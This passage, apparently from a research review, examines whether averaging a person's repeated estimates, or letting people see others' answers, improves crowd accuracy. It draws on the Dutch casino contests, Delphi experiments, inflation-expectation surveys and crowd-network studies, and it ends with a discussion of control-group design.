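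The repeated-estimate experiments don't settle whether priming affects the second answer. Müller-Trede gave students an unrelated task between rounds, and Steegen and colleagues shuffled their questions, but neither compared people who saw different material between answers. To measure priming, an experimenter could randomly assign people to answer a question about either private flying or crowded cities before asking them about airports again.

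If such an effect exists, it could move second answers toward the truth or away from it. If different people see different questions, the shifts may largely cancel out in a large crowd.

### Whether people remember more the second time

People typically recall more of a poem or a list of words over repeated attempts, even when nobody corrects them. If the same happened with estimates, second answers should improve. In the example with remembered cases, someone who thought of four cases instead of three would reduce their error from 500 to 400.

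The experiments show little sign of improvement in second answers. They were less accurate than first answers in all six sets of quiz data from Vul and Pashler's experiment and its successors, and about equally accurate in Müller-Trede's study. The request for a *different* answer may have hidden some improvement in the quiz data. Another possible explanation is that people mostly replace the first set of facts instead of adding to it. A second answer based on three new cases would be no better than the first, but averaging the two would use all six cases, and the error would fall to 300.

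Researchers could test this directly by asking people to list the facts they considered for each answer. If the second list mostly repeats the first, the answers should be similar and averaging them should gain little. If it contains mostly new facts, averaging should gain more, and if it contains the old facts plus several new ones, the second answer should be more accurate by itself. Making the first list might change what people remember the second time, so the experiment would also need a group that answers twice without listing anything.

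## Records from guessing contests and surveys

Laboratory experiments on repeated estimates usually involve a few hundred people. Contests and surveys can supply far more answers, often from people with money at stake and with days or weeks between answers. However, their organisers seldom control who answers again or what people do in the meantime.

### Three contests in Dutch casinos

In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to Holland Casino, a state-owned chain, could guess how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The container held imitation pearls in the first year, pearls and diamonds in the second, and casino chips in the third. The closest guess won €100,000. Sixteen people guessed the exact number in 2013 and shared the prize, but only one person did so in each of the later years.

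Van Dolder and van den Assem obtained all of the entries, about 1.2 million. Visitors received a login code that they could use in the casino or at home, and they could submit up to five guesses at once.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 12,564 | 23,363 | 22,186 |
| Players | 163,719 | 154,790 | 162,275 |
| Guesses per player | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Players who guessed more than once | 37% | 38% | 38% |
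| Players who guessed five times or more | 9% | 11% | 11% |

The casinos revealed nothing about the contents during a contest, but players could talk to each other, find a better way of estimating, or look at the container again on their next visit.

Some guesses were so large that the arithmetic mean in 2015 was 224,278, about ten times the true number. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale. A mean squared error of 3.12 on this scale means that guesses typically missed by a factor of nearly six.

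| Contest | Error of first | Error of second | Error of average | Gain over first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| 2014 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 0.57 |
| 2015 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 | 0.49 |

Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 14% to 21%. In 2013, it reduced the typical miss from a factor of about 5.8 to 4.8, but the estimates were still very poor.

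Second guesses were more accurate than first guesses in all three years, but less accurate in the laboratory quizzes. This improvement accounts for part of the gain from averaging (30% in 2013 and 15% in 2015, by the averaging identity), and the rest comes from the gap between the two guesses. The entries alone can't show whether players learned something or simply blended a fresh estimate with their first one.

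### Why one person's average levels off

For players who guessed five or ten times, averaging more of a player's own answers kept reducing the error, but by less each time. Van Dolder and van den Assem fitted the same kind of curve as Rauhut and Lorenz, in which the error after t answers is a/t + b, where a is the variance of a person's noise and b is the average squared bias. As t grows, a/t shrinks towards zero and the error approaches b.

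In these contests, a player who misjudges the volume of the glass will probably make a similar error on every guess. Another player may overestimate how tightly pearls pack together. Averaging different players' guesses partly cancels such errors.

The value of endless guessing therefore depends on the size of the noise relative to these personal biases. If s is the variance of the noise and p is the variance of the personal biases, averaging unlimited answers from one person is as accurate as averaging one answer from each of 1 + s/p people.

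In the contests, personal bias had about twice the variance of noise. At that ratio, averaging two answers from one person is as accurate as averaging one answer each from 1.2 people. Five answers are equivalent to 1.36 people, ten to 1.43, and an unlimited number to 1.5.

Van Dolder and van den Assem first calculated higher values. Averaging five answers from one person was as accurate as averaging one answer each from 1.44 to 1.66 people. The equivalent was 1.63 to 1.96 people for ten answers and 1.59 to 2.06 for unlimited answers. But later guesses were also more accurate, so each additional guess improved the average both by adding to the number of guesses and by being better than the earlier ones. To remove this second advantage, van Dolder and van den Assem repeated the analysis with each player's guesses in random order, and the value for unlimited answers fell to between 1.46 and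 1.57 people.

They conclude that the average of many answers from one person is "barely better" than the average of two answers from different people. This slightly overstates the accuracy of the single person's average, since most of these figures are below two.

Even the lower figures may overstate the effect of repetition alone. If a player moves from 3,000 to 10,000 after talking to a friend, shuffling the order of the guesses doesn't remove the effect of the conversation. The difference between the two guesses still counts as noise, which makes averaging one player's guesses look more useful than it would be if nobody had learned anything.

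### What the natural delays show

Some players submitted their first two guesses together, while others waited weeks between them. For guesses submitted together, the correlation was above 0.8, about 15% of pairs fell on opposite sides of the truth, and averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, averaging reduced it by about 30%. The correlation settled at about 0.5 after several weeks, by which time more than a quarter of pairs fell on opposite sides of the truth.

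Van Dolder and van den Assem take this as a sign that the benefit of waiting is more robust than the replication by Steegen and colleagues suggested. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because these percentages compare the error of the average with the mean error of the two guesses, and by a similar measure waiting also helped in the replication. There, the reduction in error rose from 10% to 16%, but the gain over the first answer did not grow.

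Players who guessed at least five times provide better evidence on that point. For those whose median time between guesses was half a day or less, averaging five guesses was as accurate as averaging the first guesses of 1.29 to 1.44 other players. For those whose median was more than six days, the equivalent was 1.74 to 1.93 players. Poor later guesses would have lowered these figures. Some of the increase reflects learning, but a benefit of delay remained when van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the guesses.

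They also estimated how quickly the resemblance between a person's guesses fades. The part that depends on the delay halves about every eight days, so roughly a sixth of it would be left after three weeks. If that part disappeared, unlimited guesses from one person would be as useful as guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people. Making more guesses can make up for not waiting. Five guesses made within about half a day of each other were at least roughly as good as two made more than six days apart.

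These delays were not randomly assigned, so van Dolder and van den Assem advise some caution. Someone who enters five numbers at once may be treating them like lottery tickets, while someone who enters again a month later may have thought about the problem in between. The prize may also have encouraged hedging, because only the closest guess won and entering the same number twice was pointless. The payments in Rauhut and Lorenz's experiment may also have encouraged hedging.

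### The distance from Paris to Moscow

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the method on one question in his 2022 reader survey. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that 6,942 readers (6,924 elsewhere in the article) twice estimated the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. The survey form, *2022 ACX Survey Results*, shows 13 other questions between the two estimates. Several required numerical answers, including the price of Bitcoin in 2030 and, just before the second estimate, the reader's number of unread emails.

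Readers' first answers were off by 918 km on average, and their second answers by 967 km. The arithmetic mean of each reader's two answers was off by 916 km, practically no better than the first answer alone. When Alexander used the geometric mean instead, the error was 940 km. Combining the first answers of two different readers reduced the error to 714 km.

Alexander then removed answers below 200 km, which barely reaches beyond the Paris area, and above 40,000 km, the Earth's circumference. The errors became 858 km for the first answer, 898 km for the second, 845 km for the arithmetic mean and 873 km for the geometric mean. The differences were now all statistically significant, but the largest gain over the first answer was still only 13 km.

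The arithmetic mean's advantage may be specific to this question. The arithmetic mean of two different positive numbers is always higher than their geometric mean, so it does better when both answers are too low. For answers of 1,500 and 2,500 km, the arithmetic mean is 2,000 and the geometric mean about 1,936. For 3,000 and 5,000, which are both too high, the geometric mean is closer. Alexander points out that nobody can check from a single question whether choices like this, or removing outliers, would help on other questions, and calls the result suggestive.

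The request for the second answer is a larger problem, because it told readers to suppose that their first guess was "off by a non-trivial amount". This was a useful warning for anyone who had guessed 1,000 km, but it was misleading for anyone who had guessed 2,500 km, since following it meant giving up an almost perfect answer. The survey therefore measures how people respond to being told they are wrong, which isn't quite the same as how they respond to being asked again.

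Alexander also took the geometric mean of readers' errors to limit the influence of outliers, but this gives these spoiled answers a lot of weight. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it is very sensitive to answers that are almost right. A reader who moves from 2,500 to 3,000 km goes from an error of 14 km to one of 514 km, about 37 times as large. About nine readers would have to move from 1,000 to 1,500 km to offset that. Since 2,500 is a natural round number to guess, the survey may well understate how much a second answer helps when measured by squared error.

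### What people do between answers

Surveys of inflation expectations give some idea of how much people's estimates can change between answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks the same households every month, for up to a year, how much they think prices will rise. Households usually overestimate inflation. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that people's forecasts for the coming year were 1.2 percentage points lower in their second survey than in their first, and 2.6 points lower by their twelfth. Their forecasts also became more accurate.

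Inflation changes from month to month, so this isn't quite the same question twice. But the survey gives people no information about inflation between rounds, and Kim and Binder think being asked makes them look up figures, talk to acquaintances or pay more attention to prices. Forecasts of people's own earnings changed much less, as one would expect if people already follow their earnings closely. In a separate University of Michigan survey, repeat participants usually expected less inflation than newcomers, but in 2021, when inflation was rising sharply, they expected more. Kim and Binder can't entirely rule out that people just get better at expressing the same belief as a number.

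Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, grouped households by how many times they had answered the New York survey and analysed each group's average forecast. The average forecast improved with experience, almost entirely because crowd bias shrank, whereas averaging a person's own answers improves accuracy by reducing noise.

Repetition can also make people careless. In *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area*, Gautier and Montornès (2025) studied more than 950,000 responses to a similar survey by the European Central Bank. After a year, people's forecasts were about 2 percentage points lower, but better forecasting could explain only about half of the change. Experienced participants more often said that prices would stay the same, which may be a quick way to get through the questionnaire. Careless answers like this can improve accuracy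 even when people have learned nothing. If inflation turns out to be 2%, a careless answer of 0% is closer than a considered answer of 10%.

### Who chooses to answer again

Fewer than four in ten casino players guessed more than once, so the results for repeated guesses leave out most players. If players guessed again because they doubted their first guess, their answers were probably noisier than other people's, and averaging their guesses would help them more than it would help a typical player.

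Self-selection can also make guesses appear to improve with repetition. Suppose half the players in a contest typically miss by 30 points and the other half by 10, and only the better half play again. The average error falls from 20 in the first round to 10 in the second, although nobody has improved. Van Dolder and van den Assem avoid this problem by comparing first and later guesses from the same players.

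The inflation researchers also checked whether dropout could explain the change. In the New York data that Mitchell and colleagues used, 5,969 of 18,961 participants completed all twelve surveys, and those who reached the twelfth were older, more educated and better with numbers than newcomers. The improvement was similar whether or not the analysis included people who dropped out. Kim and Binder also found a similar fall in expectations among people who took part no more than six times. Dropout therefore doesn't explain the change, though these checks don't show how people who never came back would have answered.

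Fiechter and Kornell's asterisk experiment offers a check on the casino results because everyone in it had to answer repeatedly. Their fitted curves imply that averaging unlimited estimates from one untrained person would have been about as accurate as averaging one estimate each from 2.2 people, close to the upper end of the casino figures. After training, the equivalent was about 1.3 people. These are rough values from a small experiment with a different task, but they suggest that self-selection isn't the main reason averaging one person's guesses helps so little in the casino data.

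Fiechter and Kornell also cite earlier research in which crowds became more accurate when people could choose which questions to answer, probably because they chose the ones they knew most about. Such people may gain little from averaging their own answers, like the people trained on asterisks. Self-selection could therefore make averaging one's own answers look more useful than it is for people in general if people return because they doubt their first answer, or less useful if they return because they know the subject well.

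## Crowd experiments with several rounds

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced at the RAND Corporation in 1953, panel members answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. The panel's estimate is usually the median of the final answers. If that median is more accurate than the median of the first answers, the improvement may come from seeing the summary, from answering a second time, or from both.

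The early accounts don't separate the effect of repetition from that of feedback. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reports that accuracy increased "with iteration", but every new round also brought feedback. Dalkey (1969) then tested repetition alone in *The Delphi Method*.

The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Eleven groups answered 20 questions each. Between rounds, participants saw their group's median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the answers). The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51, and stayed equally accurate on 80. When accuracy changed, it improved 64% of the time, and no group's median got worse on more questions than it improved on.

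### Dalkey's two tests without feedback

In the first test, one group answered 20 questions and answered them again 24 hours later without feedback. Its members then saw the usual summary and answered a third time. A parallel group received feedback before both of its later rounds. The second test had a half-hour gap and no parallel group. The table shows the number of questions on which the median became more accurate, stayed the same or became less accurate.

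| Group | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 | Round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, feedback only before round 3 | 9 / 2 / 9 | 6 / 8 / 6 | 9 / 2 / 9 |
| First test, feedback before rounds 2 and 3 | 8 / 7 / 5 | 5 / 11 / 4 | 10 / 4 / 6 |
| Second test, feedback only before round 3 | 4 / 9 / 7 | 9 / 6 / 5 | 10 / 4 / 6 |

Dalkey concludes that groups without feedback either stayed the same or got worse, and that the same groups showed "definite improvement" once they received it. The first claim matches the table, but the second is true of only one of the two groups. In the first test, the group's median improved on six questions and got worse on six after feedback. In the second, it improved on nine and got worse on five, but 14 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time.

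Across the two tests, 13 medians improved and 16 got worse without feedback, so 45% of the changes were improvements, compared with 64% in the main results. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% interval for the 45% is about 28% to 62%. This is some evidence that feedback had an effect beyond that of repetition, but only 29 medians changed. Counting improvements also ignores their size, so a median that moves from 50 to 49 counts as much as one that moves from 50 to 35.

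The accuracy of the median changed on 18 of the 20 questions after a day, but on only 11 after half an hour. This is consistent with people remembering their first answers better after half an hour than after a day, but the two tests used different people and different questions.

### How feedback could move a median

Dalkey points out that if everyone moved toward the group's median, the median would stay where it was. It moves only if some people cross it, so convergence alone can't explain why the median improved.

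Part of the explanation is that the people who kept their first answers, whom Dalkey calls holdouts, tended to be more accurate than those who changed theirs. Suppose the truth is 32, half the group are holdouts whose answers average 36, and the other half's answers average 60, so the group's mean is 48. If the second half move halfway to that mean, their average falls to 54. The group's mean then falls to 45, closer to the truth, because the less accurate half moved toward the holdouts' answers while the holdouts kept theirs.

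Dalkey also found that, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He was unsure whether feedback caused this pattern or only allowed it. Repetition alone could produce some of it, because people whose first answer was unusually bad for them will tend to do better on a fresh attempt. Running the same analysis on groups without feedback would have helped show whether it did, but Dalkey's figures cover only changes after feedback.

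Feedback also helped in later Delphi research. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, cite a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which people who received statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who received nothing. This comparison isolates the effect of feedback but doesn't show whether the people without feedback got better, got worse or stayed the same.

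### Answering again alone or after a discussion

Gürçay and colleagues also ran a repetition-only control. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building and the share of Americans with a pet. In the control condition, 92 students answered each question twice without contact with anyone else. In the other two conditions, students in groups of 8 to 10 saw each other's first answers and discussed them online for 90 seconds before answering again. One of these conditions paid students for individual accuracy, and the other paid them for the accuracy of their group's median.

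The next table shows the number of questions on which the median individual error fell, stayed the same or rose between the two answers. The last column shows how many had a statistically significant improvement.

| Condition | Fell | Same | Rose | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Discussion, paid for own accuracy | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Discussion, paid for group accuracy | 9 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

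(The test uses every person's change, so it can find an improvement even on a question where the median error did not fall.)

People working alone were as likely to get worse as to get better. Of the 16 questions, they came closest to a significant improvement (p = 0.07) on the height of the tallest building, which was 2,723 feet. Their median error fell from 1,770 to 1,673 feet. Among people who discussed the question and earned money for their own accuracy, the median error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet.

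Without the control group, some of the gains after discussion would be easy to misread. For American economic output per person, the median error in the discussion groups with individual payments fell from 17,000 to 12,184 dollars, which was statistically significant. It fell almost as much, from 17,184 to 12,816 dollars, among people who had discussed nothing, though that fall wasn't significant and may well be chance.

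The difference between none of 16 and 12 of 16 is probably slightly exaggerated. The tests treat members of a discussion group as independent, although they had all read the same chat, which makes the gains from discussion look more certain than they are. The discussion groups also had 90 extra seconds with each question, and Gürçay and colleagues describe no matching pause for people working alone. The extra time is unlikely to explain much, because when Dalkey varied the time allowed for almanac questions, errors were lowest at around 30 seconds and somewhat higher at one or two minutes.

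The conditions also differed in the accuracy of their first answers. On the share of American land that Texas occupies, the first answers of people working alone had a median error of 6.9 percentage points, while those in the two sets of discussion groups had errors of 4.9 and 2.9. Comparing only final answers would count this initial difference as an effect of discussion. Comparing the changes from first to final answers avoids this problem.

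### Five rounds in Zürich

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues is the best-known evidence against letting members of a crowd see each other's answers. In each of twelve sessions, twelve people answered six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on two others, and only their own previous answer on the remaining two. Each session took the questions and conditions in a different random order, and each condition had 24 groups of answers, four for each question.

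Rauhut and Lorenz's study of repeated guessing appears to use the same answers given without information from others, since the questions, payments and 48 people per question all match. The two papers therefore don't provide independent evidence about repetition.

Lorenz and colleagues describe the changes in this control condition as "almost null". The crowd's diversity and error barely changed over the five rounds. Rauhut and Lorenz had found that averaging one person's five answers reduced error. The two results are compatible because averaging across rounds cancels noise, whereas the crowd's estimate in round five uses only that round's answers.

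When people saw each other's answers, diversity fell sharply and crowd error changed little. Control participants, who answered five times without seeing others' answers, did not converge. The loss of diversity therefore came from seeing others' answers rather than from repetition, which might have led people to drop their wildest guesses, for example.

The first answers, given before any feedback, seemed more diverse in the control condition than in the other two, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may answer more cautiously from the start when they know others will see their answers.

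### Subtracting the repetition effect

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), a team led by Joshua Becker had groups of 40 people answer questions about pictures three times, with one minute for each answer. Some answers were counts or amounts, such as the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a meal, and others were percentages, such as the share of people in a crowd wearing hats.

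Each person in 13 decentralised networks saw the average answer of four other members between rounds. Eight control groups, with 320 people in all, used the same screens but saw no information about others. Becker's team measured errors as absolute distances from the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| | First answer | Third answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, control | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
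| Individual error, network | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Crowd error, control | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Crowd error, network | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

Individual error fell by 0.20 more in the network than in the control, and crowd error fell by 0.07 more. By this calculation, repetition accounts for about an eighth of the network's improvement on each measure, and seeing other people's answers accounts for the rest.

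Individuals in the control groups improved by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.01). This is one of the few signs that people's later answers can be better than their first ones when they have learned nothing in between. The change in the control groups' crowd error was not significant, and rounding makes it look larger than it was. The changes for the eight groups, listed in the appendix, average only 0.004.

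Those figures give a rough 95% interval for the effect of repetition on crowd error, from a reduction of about 0.06 to an increase of about 0.05. After subtracting that effect, the interval for the effect of seeing others' answers is a reduction of about 0.01 to 0.12. The crowd probably benefited from the exchange, but eight control groups are too few to say precisely by how much. For individual error, the interval is a reduction of about 0.14 to 0.26, far from zero.

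The control groups and the networks also answered different mixes of questions, which complicates comparing them. Six of the eight control groups answered questions about counts and amounts, compared with six of the 13 networks. The appendix makes it possible to separate the two kinds of question. A minus sign means that the error fell.

| Questions | Groups (control, network) | Individual error: control | Individual error: network | Crowd error: control | Crowd error: network |
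|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and amounts | 6, 6 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Percentages | 2, 7 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Crowds improved more on the percentage questions whether or not they saw other people's answers, and most of the networks had percentage questions. When each question type is analysed separately, the benefit of the exchange for crowd error is about 0.05 for counts and amounts and 0.04 for percentages, rather than 0.07. The benefit for individual error hardly changes, at 0.18 and 0.19.

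On the percentage questions, crowd error fell more than half as much in the control groups as in the networks, even though the control groups saw no one else's answers. That estimate comes from only two control groups, so it could easily be far off. Still, it means that the simple subtraction probably understates the effect of repetition and overstates the effect of the exchange.

The change in crowd error also varied across the eight control groups, from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.10, which the averages do not show. One crowd that only answered again therefore improved by as much as the average network did. A researcher who had tested only that crowd, with a discussion between the rounds, would probably have credited the discussion with the improvement.

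### Why Lorenz and Becker disagree

In the control groups of both experiments, the crowd's estimate hardly changed when people answered again without new information. Repetition therefore can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, while crowds in the decentralised networks became more accurate. The difference must come from how people used the information they received or how the researchers scored the result.

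Part of the disagreement is about whether individual or crowd error matters. When diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, individual error has to fall. That happened in Zürich too, where, as the critic Farrell pointed out, seeing others' answers improved people's individual estimates. *Reply to Farrell* (2011) answers that such improvement can accompany "collective tunnel vision". Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zürich data with different statistical tests and with plain distances instead of logarithms, and found that social influence had helped, as in their own experiment.

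Lorenz and colleagues focused more on what an outside observer could learn from the crowd. They sorted the answers and counted how many places the range had to extend from the middle to include the truth. When participants received information about others' answers, the range had to extend about one place further on each side than in the control condition. Someone relying on such a crowd would see close agreement around a number that might be wrong.

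The choice of scale also affects crowd error. The Zürich team used logarithms, so their crowd estimate was in effect the geometric mean, while Becker's team used the arithmetic mean of the original numbers. In the earlier example, the crowd was split between 10 and 1,000 and the truth was 100. If everyone moves halfway toward 100 in proportional terms, the answers become about 32 and 316. The geometric mean stays at 100, so on the logarithmic scale the crowd has lost diversity without becoming more accurate. The arithmetic mean falls from 505 to 174, which is much closer to the truth.

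Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found in existing data that people combine their own estimate with other people's in roughly this proportional way. They consider this harmful when the crowd is biased, because sharing estimates then moves individuals closer to a wrong number.

But Becker's networks improved most on percentages, where nobody can overestimate by a factor of a thousand, so scale can't be the whole explanation. Another reason for the improvement is that people further from the truth revised their answers more, even when they were equally far from their neighbours' answers (the correlation was 0.25). Accurate people therefore pulled the others toward them, much like Dalkey's holdouts.

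People's first answers also affect whether the crowd's mean moves toward the truth. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, look at the share of people whose first answers are on the same side of the mean as the truth. Suppose the truth is 32 and five people answer 10, 25, 30, 35 and 100. The mean is 40, and four of the five answers are below it, as is the truth. If one person, chosen at random, sways the group a little, the mean has an 80% chance of moving toward the truth. If the truth were 45, the chance would be 20%.

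The share of people on the same side of the mean as the truth also depends on whether the mean is arithmetic or geometric. On the question about Switzerland's population density, the arithmetic mean of the first answers was far too high, and most people's answers were below it. The geometric mean was somewhat too low, and only about half of the people were above it. Almost any influence should therefore have improved the arithmetic mean, but it had only about an even chance of improving the geometric mean.

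Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, using simulations and four earlier datasets with 2,885 people. They find that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how the first answers are distributed and how concentrated influence is in a few people.

The kind of information people saw also mattered. In one of the Zürich conditions, they saw the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous answers had pushed far above what most people had said. The geometric mean of the first answers was somewhat too low for all six questions, so seeing a much higher number drew people toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that crowd error fell slightly under social influence, especially in this condition. The same display would presumably make the crowd less accurate on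 questions where typical answers are already too high. The results of the two experiments are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found a large loss of diversity, a clear gain in individual accuracy and a small reduction in crowd error, though that reduction was statistically clear only in the larger experiment.

### Discussed and undiscussed questions

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, used a different control: questions that people answered twice without discussing them. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Afterwards they answered all eight again on their own.

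The main analyses use the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. On the four questions the groups had discussed, individual error fell by 31%, and averages of the revised answers were much more accurate than averages of the first answers. On the four undiscussed questions, the error of the crowd's average fell by less than 3%, regardless of crowd size.

The comparison rules out several explanations that would apply to all eight questions. If the gains had come from the audience warming up, becoming more careful or getting used to estimating, answers to the undiscussed questions should have improved as well. A second attempt alone is also very unlikely to have produced the gains, unless something about the discussed questions made repetition unusually helpful.

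That last possibility remains open because everyone discussed the same four questions. If people had more to remember about those questions, or if their first answers left more room for improvement, answers to them could have improved more even without a discussion. Having half of the groups discuss the other four questions would have dealt with this. People also spent an extra minute thinking about the discussed questions and heard them three times rather than twice.

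The undiscussed questions were not entirely free of outside influence either. People who had just learned from four strangers that their guesses were usually too low might have raised their other answers as well. This would make the repetition effect look larger than it was, so the true effect on accuracy was perhaps even closer to zero. But people wrote all their answers on one folded sheet of paper and could have turned back to their first ones. If many copied them, the experiment measured the effect of answering again without rethinking the question.

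Navajas and colleagues offer a second argument against repetition as the explanation. The agreed answer of a single group of five was no more accurate than the average of its members' first answers, and the same was true when the agreed answers of two groups were averaged. They argue that if people had improved just by thinking again, even a single group should have done better. This is weaker evidence than the results from the undiscussed questions, because a group's agreed answer also depends on who speaks up and who gives way. Thinking again could have made the members more accurate, and a bad discussion could have cancelled the gain.

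The advantage was clear with more groups. The average of four agreed answers, from 20 people in all, had an error 49% lower than the average of the 1,400 first answers. A second attempt alone would be unlikely to produce an effect that large, given how little the answers to the undiscussed questions changed. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports a chatroom study with a similar design, and its undiscussed questions allow the same comparison.

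### Recent experiments without a repetition-only group

Many experiments still compare different kinds of information without a group that receives none. After reanalyzing older data, Becker and colleagues ran a new experiment on 4,000 people in groups of 20. Members of each group answered one question, then either discussed it in a chatroom for three minutes or saw each other's numbers over several rounds. The group's mean became more accurate in 54 of the 100 discussions and in 45 of the 100 exchanges of numbers.

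It's hard to tell from these figures whether discussion or numbers helped, because nobody answered again without information, though the figures are reasonable for comparing the two, which was the experiment's purpose. Small random changes in people's answers would move the mean closer to the truth about half the time, and neither 54% nor 45% differs significantly from that. Random changes would help less often if the crowd started out very accurate, since almost any change would then make it worse, as Dalkey had already noticed. In the eight control groups of the network experiment, crowd error fell in five and rose in three.

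In the experiment, the effect of discussion varied with the first answers. When most people were on the same side of the mean as the truth, 69% of discussions improved the mean, compared with 40% when most were on the other side. Repetition could contribute to this pattern if answering again tended to move people toward the majority's side, but there is no obvious reason why it would.

In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), 150 groups of four estimated the temperature of an imaginary room over 25 rounds. In all three conditions, members saw estimates from the rest of their group from the second round onward, so even the control doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The control differed from the other two conditions in that the experimenters added no noise to the communication between members.

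That comparison is right for measuring the effect of noisy communication, but it can't show how people's estimates would have changed if they had answered 25 times alone. Everyone also saw a correct thermometer reading in each round, so even a group without contact would have had information besides memory. Any improvement over the 25 rounds could come from the thermometer, the other members or practice with the task.

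### How large the effect is for a crowd

When people answer again within minutes, the crowd's error hardly changes on average. In the network experiment, the control groups' crowd error changed by about half a percent, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% lower to 7% higher. In Buenos Aires it fell by less than 3%, and in Zürich it barely changed. Without feedback, Dalkey's groups got worse slightly more often than they improved, but there were too few cases to tell which is more common.

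The blending model predicts almost no change for very large crowds, but in the earlier example it reduced the squared error of a ten-person crowd by about 16%. The crowds of twelve in Zürich showed no such improvement, and in Buenos Aires even averages of five people hardly improved when the questions had not been discussed. People who have just answered may repeat themselves instead of mixing in a fresh estimate, or change their answers in ways that are no better than noise. They may also differ more in their lasting biases than the example assumed, as the casino players did.

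A crowd's mean can also move if people revise their answers in the same direction, but there is little sign of this either. The network experiment's control groups completed 34 estimation tasks, and their answers did not shift significantly between the first and third rounds on any task, after a correction for the number of tests. With 40 people per task, the tests could have missed moderate shifts, but a strong common drift should have shown up on at least one task.

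Individual error fell by 3% in the network experiment's control groups, while people working alone in Pennsylvania showed no consistent change. In the laboratory quizzes, second answers were usually worse than first answers. These differences are small compared with the drops in individual error of 23% in the networks and 31% after discussions in Buenos Aires.

All of these figures come from people who answered again soon afterwards, except for one group that Dalkey asked again after 24 hours. In Zürich, people could also see their previous answers. Delphi panels and forecasting groups may wait weeks between rounds, during which people forget their answers, read the news and talk to colleagues. The casino players' second guesses were more accurate than their first, and repeated surveys reduced the crowd's bias about inflation. A control group that answers again after five minutes is not a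 suitable comparison for a panel that meets again after a month.

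## How to separate repetition from information in a study

Suppose researchers ask people to estimate a quantity, show them other people's answers, and ask again, and the mean squared error falls from 100 to 85. The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement came from seeing the other answers unless they also have a control group that estimates twice without seeing them.

A simple before-and-after comparison can still show whether different information has different effects. In *Crowd control* (2020), 216 students answered 36 questions twice, and before each second answer they saw between 1 and 11 estimates from other members of their group. The experimenters varied the number of estimates and how they selected them. Repetition can't explain a difference between seeing three estimates and seeing nine, because students answered twice either way.

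### What each extra group shows

Suppose a control group also answers twice but receives no new information, and its error falls from 100 to 95. The researchers then credit 5 points of the information group's 15-point drop in error to repetition and the other 10 to the information.

A third group can show whether having already answered changes how people use the information. Its members see the information first and answer only once. Suppose their error is 88.

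| | No information | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the first time | 100 | 88 |
| Answering for the second time | 95 | 85 |

The information reduces error by 12 points for people who haven't answered before and by 10 for people who have. A prior answer makes the information slightly less useful in this example, perhaps because people hold on to their first number. If the two effects added up, the fresh group's error would have been 90. An error of 93 would have meant that answering first makes the information more useful, perhaps because people who have already thought about a question can better judge other people's answers.

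The figure of 10 is the right one for a Delphi panel, whose members always answer before they see the summary. A forecast published for readers who have not yet formed a view needs the figure of 12, which can be found just by comparing the fresh informed group with uninformed first answers. That comparison does not measure the effect of repetition.

Methodologists call the full arrangement a Solomon four-group design. In an estimation study, the first answers of the people who answer twice can usually replace the fourth group, so the researchers need only three. This works if they assign people at random and ask everyone at about the same time. If the second round comes weeks later, some people should answer for the first time in that round, because news in the meantime may have changed what people know.

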